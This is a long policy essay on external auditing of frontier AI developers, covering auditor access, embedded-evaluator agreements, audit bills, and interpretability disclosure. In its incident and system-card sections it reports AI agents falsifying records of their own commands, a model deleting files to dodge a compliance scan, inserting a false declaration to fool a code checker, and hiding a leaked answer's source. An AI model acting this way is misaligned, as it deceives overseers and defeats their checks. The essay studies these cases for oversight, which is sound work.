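Some companies have also argued that deeper access is unnecessary. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. AuditBench gives it a little support, though the evidence concerns access to activations rather than code. But in the experiment with swapped responses, an auditor who saw only the final predictions could not detect the cheating.

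Most of the risks have practical remedies. Auditors can run their analyses on the developer's computers, through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. They also suggest secure research rooms and the kind of legal terms other industries use for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. It points out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and possible buyers on controlled terms.

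They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. But if the developer runs that system, the auditor has to trust the developer about the material they came to check. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) think that technical means and safeguards from other industries can probably deal with the main problems, but they want better tools to make controlled access cheaper and more secure.

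A developer can also give auditors useful data without releasing a model's weights. For each hidden layer, the lie-detection probes received only 256 numbers per reply, averaged over the whole text. A company could compute these numbers itself and give them to an auditor who trusts it to run the right model. Without that trust, the auditor would need to compute them on a system they had checked.

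### Asking for access that fits the question

Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors more access when an audit covers more or its conclusions need to be more certain. Their audits would cover the whole company, including models that only staff use, and four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as pursuing the wrong goal, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

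They define four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more non-public information and less reliance on what the company says. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Since nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, it would be realistic to demand level 2 by a given date, but not "the highest level of assurance".

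An access level describes a whole audit, but an auditor usually has several questions that require different kinds of access. The experiments suggest roughly the following for each question.

| Question | Access to ask for |
|---|---|
| How often does the model break its rules in ordinary work? | Many queries to the version that people actually use |
| Is the developer showing the auditor the model's real responses? | Activations from several layers, including some near the input |
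| Does the model have an objective that it conceals? | Plain-text prompting, control over how answers begin, activations, and a search tool for the training data |
| Can the model do more than it shows? | Permission to train it further |
| Why did the model cause an incident? | The model itself, complete transcripts and the training records |

Most rows rest on only one or two experiments, so a statute should not fix this list permanently. It could instead require the developer and auditor to settle access question by question:

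> For each audit question, the auditor states what access, how many queries and how much computing power it needs. If the developer refuses any of these, the audit report must say which and record the question as unanswered.

Casper and colleagues already recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods, because readers cannot interpret a result without that information. If auditors also recorded the questions they left unanswered, readers could distinguish a finding of no concealed objective after 500 chats from one based on a search of the training data.

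An auditor might ask for everything to be safe, so the developer should be able to propose a substitute, such as more transcripts in place of access to a hidden layer. The auditor would accept the substitute only if tests on models with known faults showed that it worked about as well. If the law also required answers to certain questions before release, refusing access would delay the product.

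## Who chooses the auditor and who edits the report: the agreements and bills of 2026

An auditor with deep access may still tell the public very little if the company decides who does the audit, what they study and what they can publish. In 2026, developers set most of these terms in private contracts. The terms of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face breach are public in unusual detail, and they affected what the investigators found.

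### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed terms with the investigators on 29 July. METR sent two people, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood Research sent its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. The first six resemble questions in METR's plan for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, a fair question, but the answer could shift some of the blame to the people who designed the test.

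The investigators could not examine three topics from METR's plan: whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Findings on these topics would have been the most useful to alignment researchers trying to prevent a repeat.

The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then added about 200 more and the full record of the agents' message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back twice. By the second visit, the investigators suspected that the selected transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and put the figure at about 30%. On the third visit, they received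 about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search whose logic they could inspect, which raised coverage to a little over 90%.

They did not learn until that third visit that agents had successfully falsified records of their own commands. This finding is directly relevant to whether California's law required OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the extra visits, but it had promised only two days, and they would have missed the falsification in that time.

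The investigators took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, though it had produced about 5% of the activity under investigation. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A better agreement would let auditors run at least one model from another developer on the company's computers, as a cross-check.

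OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the scope and terms. It also allowed only thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' chains of thought. The private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest in curly brackets. METR and OpenAI disagree about why the agents attacked, and the agents' exact words are the best evidence of why, so the limit made it harder for anyone else to judge who was right.

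The investigators acknowledged that METR's dependence on good working relationships with AI companies, along with the worry about deterring future invitations, "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the drafts beyond its redactions, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI still decides whether to give METR access again, and readers can't see what an investigator without that concern would have stressed, though this doesn't mean that any statement in the report is false.

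### What the companies promised in September

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, backed a letter that set conditions for the arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

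The argument for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs. Apollo has a commercial interest here, since it works as an evaluator and offers a monitoring product. But the Hugging Face breach supports its case, because a pre-release test would not have covered the research model that did most of the damage.

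Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In public, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

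That fear is reasonable, because someone who sits among a developer's researchers for months will learn things a competitor would pay for. But another of Reuters' sources said that trade secrets overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, the way a company trained a model may be both its most valuable secret and the reason the model cheats.

### Anthropic and METR: no veto, many redactions

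Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

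METR has reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one under the old terms and one under the new. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms, which let Anthropic block publication or cut anything from the review. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. But the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's argument without the data behind it.

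The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November, after METR had received extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could not suppress this disagreement, which is the kind of finding a ban on vetoes is meant to protect.

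METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released alongside the review, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

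The company with a veto cut nothing, while Anthropic cut a great deal without having one. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's evaluators had seen far more that was worth hiding, on a subject close to its commercial advantage. Deeper access makes an evaluator's conclusions better informed but can make them harder for anyone else to check. This matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. A second opinion is most useful for evidence like that, so a company could let another evaluator read the full version under the same confidentiality rules and say publicly whether it agrees.

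### OpenAI and its four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the organisation's terms. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, studying the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They will have access to raw chains of thought, many past transcripts, and at least one model otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access.

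| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Six days in July and August | From October | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Seven questions about one breach | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| What the company can keep out | Non-public information, and all but thirty quotations of raw reasoning | Non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
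| What evaluators can say about the limits | The scope and terms, and whether important redactions remain unexplained | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | What access OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected the conclusions |
| Payment | No fee, free use of models | No fee, under METR's usual policy | No fee, computing costs covered |

The most damaging term in the table lets Transluce study internal-only models but not publish what it finds about them. If the same rule had applied in August, METR could have published almost nothing about the Hugging Face breach, which was carried out mostly by an internal model. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but researchers elsewhere will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released.

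Transluce won the right to report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Reporting refusals reveals no company secrets, and it lets readers distinguish a clean result from an incomplete search. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain its own limits, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo's six evaluators have four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them. They will examine whether training rewards this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning.

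Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners, given that nobody forced OpenAI to do anything, but thinks the company may be retreating from what Altman pledged on 12 September. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, though the two sides haven't settled the details. That assessment will be a good test of whether the pilot was a first step toward what Altman promised or a substitute for it.

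A right to delay publication can be harmless or serious, depending on how long the delay can last. A company needs time to fix a security hole before a report describes it, but a late report can be useless. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI their first draft nine days before California's official told legislators that the breach was not reportable. The public report came out only after that, on the same day as OpenAI's own. In that case the extra weeks greatly improved the report. An agreement could still set a fixed limit, such as 30 days, and let the company extend it only for a named security flaw that it is still repairing.

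### Who pays, and who else has an interest

METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they assess in this way, but other evaluators do. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Accenture will test Anthropic's models, their alignment and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, while also saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

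Anthropic's own standard is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees. But it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in late 2025 the two companies set up a joint group to help Accenture's clients use Claude, so a harsh report on Claude would be bad for that business. When Accenture or any other firm that sells audits comments on how much auditing the law should require, legislators should remember that the firm would profit from requiring more.

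Conflicts of interest can also make an assessor too harsh. Goodfire, an interpretability company that is one of OpenAI's assessors, received investment in 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help. Curi (2026) also reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. An evaluator with strong views about AI can still measure a model correctly, but published methods and repeatable tests would help people who don't share those views to believe the result.

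Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A member of the public could reasonably ask each company to publish its auditor's contract, with any commercial details removed. The contract would show who can cut what from the report, and anyone could check whether the company had published it.

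### What the laws and bills would change

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The main weakness of every agreement described so far is that a developer can avoid scrutiny by not inviting anyone. Developers in Illinois will no longer be able to do this once the audits start in 2028.

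Two California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, would in its 2025 form have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was more modest. In its 2025 form, it would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have published information about them and accepted complaints of misconduct. The legislative session for both bills ended on 31 August 2026, and failed bills do not carry over to the next one, so campaigners should check the legislature's record before asking anyone to vote for either.

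The most ambitious proposal is the federal FRONTIER Act, which would sort developers into tiers by size and require annual compliance audits. It provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that the government licenses to assess AI risk. It would also allow emergency orders and displace state laws. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

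Licensing is an improvement on the present agreements because a government that grants a licence can also revoke it. An IVO that approved a dangerous model could lose its whole business, whereas today an evaluator is more likely to lose work by being too strict. This threat depends on the government's ability to notice bad audits, so somebody would have to repeat a sample of the IVOs' work.

The bill requires mitigation to be "acceptable", and much depends on who interprets that word. Since nobody can yet show that a frontier model meets a numerical reliability threshold, an auditor would have to use judgement. If developers can choose their own IVO, they will tend to choose one whose judgement they like. Congress could reduce this problem by having the regulator publish examples of unacceptable mitigation, such as relying on monitoring that cannot stop an action in progress when the model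 has already attacked outsiders.

Annual audits are also slow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, shelved GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 in less than eleven weeks, so a yearly audit might describe several models that nobody uses any more. Emergency orders could fill part of that gap if the government hears about a problem in time. Requiring auditors to repeat the relevant part of the audit after each major model would fill more of it.

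Displacing state laws would put Illinois's audit duty at risk. That might be a good trade for a strong, enforceable national audit, but a bad one if Congress weakened the federal audits during negotiations and kept the clause that overrides the states. Constituents who support the bill could ask their representatives to keep state audit duties in force until the first federal audits are complete.

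### Compliance is not alignment

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it had promised or what the law requires, such as running the tests in its safety framework, having the right people approve the release, and keeping complete records. An alignment study examines whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend. A developer could follow a vague framework perfectly and still release a model that lies to its users. OpenAI states that it "may" consult outside experts, so an auditor would have to find it compliant with that statement whether or not it consulted any.

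The two kinds of audit also require different skills. An accounting or consulting firm could do much of a compliance audit from documents and interviews. Answering Apollo's question about whether training rewards models for undermining oversight requires people who can read training records and design experiments. A bill that requires "an independent audit" without saying which kind will probably result in a compliance audit, because it is cheaper and more firms can do it.

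Compliance audits would still help alignment research indirectly. They would give companies a reason to keep the records investigators need after an incident, and discourage them from quietly skipping tests. Sometimes the two kinds of audit can't be separated. Whether Anthropic had to act on its early warning threshold depended on how much its models were speeding up research, and METR needed weeks of technical work to reach even a tentative view. A compliance auditor without that expertise would have had to accept the company's answer.

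A legislator could therefore require two reports. One would cover compliance each year. The other would examine the developer's models, including at least one that only its staff can use, and answer a short list of questions set by the regulator. Transluce's pilot suggests that a good first question would be whether the developer's own alignment tests can detect the behaviour they are meant to detect.

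### Private verifiers or a government tester?

The case for private verifiers is mainly about people. Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and the few researchers who can do this work already belong to organisations such as METR and Apollo. Several competing verifiers would also try different methods, which is useful in a field where nobody knows the right one. Access alone is not enough, as Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has argued. She said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). (Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation.)

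The weakness of the private model is that the client picks and pays the inspector. There is good experimental evidence on this from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Ordinary auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories then polluted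 less.

The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Measuring smoke is much easier than measuring deception, and repeating an alignment test may give a different answer even when both auditors are honest. But the basic incentive is the same, and each part of the remedy has an equivalent in AI. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, a public body could assign evaluators at random, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. Random assignment would need more qualified teams than exist today. The money that Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on capacity would do more good if it went to training evaluators whom neither company chooses.

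A government tester avoids the problem of fees. The UK's AI Security Institute can run the same scenarios on models from competing companies, and it published a detailed account of its own failure when agents attacked outsiders during its tests. It cannot require a company to let it test a model, as the case of Mythos 5.1 showed, but a law could give it that power.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a different problem. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the centre from the AI Safety Institute and changed its priorities without a vote in Congress. When the centre published an unfavourable evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that autumn, Lutnick presented the result as proof of American dominance and warned against relying on foreign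 AI. The measurements may well have been sound, but a reader has reason to wonder whether the department would publish an equally damaging result about an American company as readily.

This matters for private verifiers too, because whoever licenses and assigns them can favour lenient ones. If Congress gives the centre the leading role that OpenAI proposes, it could also give the director a fixed term, let the centre publish results without the secretary's approval, and require it to test American and foreign models on the same scenarios.

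## Interpretability disclosure: what developers could be asked to publish

METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative at Anthropic, because the company treated it as confidential. A developer is free to publish its own findings, and Anthropic regularly publishes measurements of its models' internals, which few outsiders can make. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* described what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Later cards have continued the practice, so there are now examples of what alignment researchers can learn from such disclosure.

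### Probes, features and steering

Interpretability researchers look for patterns in a model's activations that correspond to something a person would recognise. The simplest kind of probe is a formula that turns activations into a score for one property, such as whether the model is treating a situation as a test. Real layers have thousands of units, but suppose a layer had only two. Researchers run the model on prompts that describe a test and on similar prompts that don't. The average activations are (4, 1) for the test prompts and (1, 3) for the others. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (3, −2), so the probe multiplies the first unit's activation by 3 and the second's by −2, then adds the results. The test prompts score 10 on average and the others score −3. A new prompt with activations (3, 1) scores 7, so the probe flags it if the researchers set the threshold halfway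 between the two averages, at 3.5.

Some ordinary prompts will score above the threshold too. Suppose a probe for lying, built in the same way, catches 90 of 100 known lies and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 honest answers, a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the model lies in only one answer out of 1,000, a million answers contain 1,000 lies. The probe catches 900 of them but also flags 9,990 honest answers, so only about one flag in twelve is a real lie. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more lies. Readers need both error rates to interpret a company's report that a probe did or did not find deception.

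A probe can find only the property its makers chose, but a sparse autoencoder lets researchers search without choosing one in advance. Most units in a network respond to many unrelated things. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) explains that this lets the network hold more concepts than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a very large collection. Each feature gets a label, such as "fake or suspicious content", based on the passages that activate it most strongly. An AI system writes most of the labels, and some will be wrong. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so these features probably cover 3% or less of the concepts in Sonnet.

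Probes and features show that a signal is present, but the signal may have no effect on what the model does. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding the signal's pattern to the activations while the model runs to strengthen the signal, or subtracting the pattern to weaken it, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. When Anthropic greatly strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

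### Claude Sonnet 4.5: how much did the model's good behaviour depend on spotting tests?

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, often for its own benefit. It misbehaved in none of them, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote in over 80% of the scenarios that the situation looked like a test. The scenarios also closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, so the perfect score might only mean that the model had learned to recognize them.

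Anthropic compared the finished model with a version from earlier in its post-training. It trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and measured which features had become more active. On the misalignment tests, several features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among the ten whose activity rose most, but they barely changed on ordinary documents.

The researchers then picked 14 signals related to fiction, fakery or testing. Ten were features, and the other four came from subtracting the activations on paired sentences, as in the probe example. The researchers lowered one signal at a time and ran the scenarios again. Lowering any of them made the model mention tests less often, and lowering some also made it start to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. As a control, the researchers lowered ten randomly chosen features by the same amount, and the model still never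 misbehaved, so disturbing the network was not enough to cause the misbehavior.

In one scenario, the model learned from company emails that a compliance scan might uncover its misconduct, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. It normally refused to delete them. With one signal lowered, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Awareness of a test might have contributed to the original refusal, but readers could not have known this from the refusal itself, which didn't mention a test.

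The effect varied a lot between tests.

| Test | Runs in which the model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with the most effective signal lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, so it probably overstates the typical effect. It also does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning somewhat. In an earlier version of the model, without steering, the strength of four of the features only weakly predicted which runs would go wrong.

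Even so, Anthropic could not have learned this from behaviour alone. Discarding every run in which the model mentioned a test would have left fewer than 20 of the 100 scenarios, and unspoken awareness could have affected those too. The steering experiment showed that some of the improvement over Sonnet 4 depended on the model recognising artificial scenarios, though probably not all of it, because Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as Sonnet 4 in the worst case the researchers could produce. The experiment gave Anthropic a specific reason to build more realistic tests. The company also recommended that every frontier model have an internal audit before release.

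### Claude Mythos Preview: what the transcript left out

By April 2026, Anthropic was also using these tools to monitor training. For Claude Mythos Preview, it chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking, and flagged a transcript when one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where Mythos Preview was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

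The company also used an activation verbalizer, an AI model that describes activations in ordinary language. In one training task, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros. It used them anyway and put a line at the top of its script declaring that it hadn't. Its text never mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer described that line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false, but the description also suggests that the model wrote it to fool an automatic check. That would point to a fault in what training rewards. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and did not test whether these activations affected what the model wrote.

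Internal evidence can also support an innocent explanation. In another case, Mythos Preview wrote an overly broad database search, which returned the answer to its task from records it was not supposed to read. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so it probably found the answer by accident. Features associated with cheating became active only later, as it decided to use the answer and hide its source. Interpretability tools were not needed to catch the cover-up, because the model had reasoned in plain text that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic saw such cover-ups only in earlier versions of the model.

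The 2026 card also includes something close to a false-alarm rate. Anthropic used the verbalizer to look for awareness of testing in simulated conversations, after removing those that openly mentioned it. It found awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly unspoken, and none in 83.0%, with the rest unclear. Anthropic then ran the same check on 465 records of internal coding sessions and found signs of awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns. Nobody was testing the model in those sessions, so each of the seven was either an error by the tool or a mistaken suspicion by the model, and the tool's false-alarm rate on this sample was at most about 0.3%. The rate may be higher in more dramatic situations, and there is no matching figure for how much awareness the tool missed. A simple probe for the same property did worse. Anthropic called it "somewhat noisy", and its results agreed only weakly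 with the verbalizer's.

When the researchers lowered three signals related to testing and monitoring, an early version of the model misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by helping users who wanted to misuse it. Deception hardly changed, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with these signals lowered, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any such change.

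Other steering results were harder to interpret. When Anthropic studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without the user's permission, raising signals for calm made these actions more common. Raising signals for frustration or paranoia made them rarer, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting. In another case, the model was searching a computer's memory for login credentials it had no permission to use. Raising a feature for unsafe code made the model stop and refuse. Lowering the same feature also ended the search, because the model no longer considered that approach. So a feature labelled "unsafe" can be active because the model is about to do something dangerous or because it is about to refuse, and a regulator who treated the activation as proof of bad intent could mistake a refusal for an attempt to cause harm.

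Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, shows another use for these readings. An early version of the model claimed to have tested two strategies for a game, although it had no way to run code. A tool similar to the verbalizer described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which suggests a lie rather than a mistake. The card lists ten patterns of this kind but does not give the frequency of any. Its section on internals reports no steering, whereas Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, from June, includes a section on lowering signals for evaluation awareness. Because Anthropic decides what to measure and report separately for each card, readers can't easily tell whether a problem is growing from one model to the next. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency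 and verifiability of the June card with those of four earlier ones and of cards from OpenAI and Google. Such comparisons would be much more useful if developers reported the same measurements each time.

### Amodei's case for disclosure

In April 2025, five months before the Sonnet 4.5 card, Amodei called for a duty to disclose this kind of work. He argued that testing from outside is especially weak against deception, because a deceptive model will try to give reassuring answers. He compared it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and bet strongly that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years. But he also thought extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

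Despite the urgency, he opposed a law requiring companies to scan their models, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He instead wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which were acting more responsibly.

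Amodei stood to gain from this proposal because a disclosure rule would have made Anthropic look good. The company was investing heavily in interpretability and hoped to turn it into a commercial advantage. That is a reason to check whether the rule would favour one company's methods, but it doesn't make the information less useful to researchers elsewhere. Amodei also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field.

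### Nanda's doubts

A month later, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argued that neither interpretability nor any other current line of research would produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems. Neel Nanda runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. He had once believed that reading a model's internals was the only realistic route to reliable safeguards. He now thinks this belief rests on a double standard, because people correctly point out that a model can fake good behaviour but overlook how much the tools for reading internals get wrong.

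The hardest problem is showing that a model is not deceptive. Finding a mechanism for deception inside the model is evidence of deception, but researchers who find none may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to be sure. Nanda still wants companies to invest in interpretability as one of several imperfect defences that fail in different ways. He later edited his post to acknowledge that Amodei had not claimed interpretability was the only reliable path.

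One reply to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* makes a good case for examining a model's internals anyway. Companies work hard to make their products sound friendly, so a commercial model's words may be a worse guide to its aims than the words of the research models that simple questioning has worked on. The commercial model's internals may have been under less pressure to look good, though that advantage could disappear if developers began training models to produce reassuring activations.

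Nanda later went further. He told Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he called simple and boring but effective. Wiblin writes that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained that his team had stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models and now worked on problems where it could measure success. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than complicated methods.

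Amodei has not given up on the larger goal. In November 2026, he still listed developers' ability to see inside a model among the factors that determine whether people keep control of it. In 2025, he had set Anthropic the target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. In its September card, however, Anthropic warned that "a sufficiently clever model" might fool its alignment assessment, and it offered the internal readings as one check among several. That approach is closer to Nanda's portfolio than to an MRI scan. Nanda makes one large exception to his forecast, since great numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs he can't foresee.

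The experiments on outside auditors give Nanda's caution some support. Tools that read activations often did no better than ordinary questioning, and lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar lies. But his argument is a reason not to trust a clean result, and it makes disclosure more valuable, because if the tools miss a lot, people deciding whether to release or use a model need to know how much.

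### What the law requires now

California enacted part of what Amodei wanted. Anthropic had suggested to the state's task force on frontier models that developers should have to disclose their safety practices, and SB 53 now requires this. But the ten topics that a developer's safety framework must cover do not include interpretability. A company that relied on evidence from inside its model would probably mention it in its release report, but a company that never looked for such evidence does not have to say so.

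### Publishing what was examined

Developers could meet this demand today, as Anthropic's cards demonstrate. The difficulty is getting reports that outsiders can compare and that don't consist of a few striking examples. A legislator could ask for something like this:

> When a developer releases a frontier model, it must state which internal properties it examined, in which versions of the model, by what methods and with what known error rates. It must also state whether it used any of these measurements in training, and what it changed because of the findings. A developer that examined no internal properties must say so.

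Developers should disclose which version of a model they studied, because much of the internal work on Mythos Preview used early versions that behaved differently from the final one. It is even more important to disclose whether interpretability results were used in training. If a developer rewards a model for keeping its deception features inactive, the model may learn to deceive in a way that those features don't detect, and later readings would miss the deception. Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, though it sometimes fixed problems in training that the monitoring had revealed. Every developer should have to state that it didn't use feature activations as a direct training signal, or explain why it can't. A list of fixes would also show whether the developer acted on what it found.

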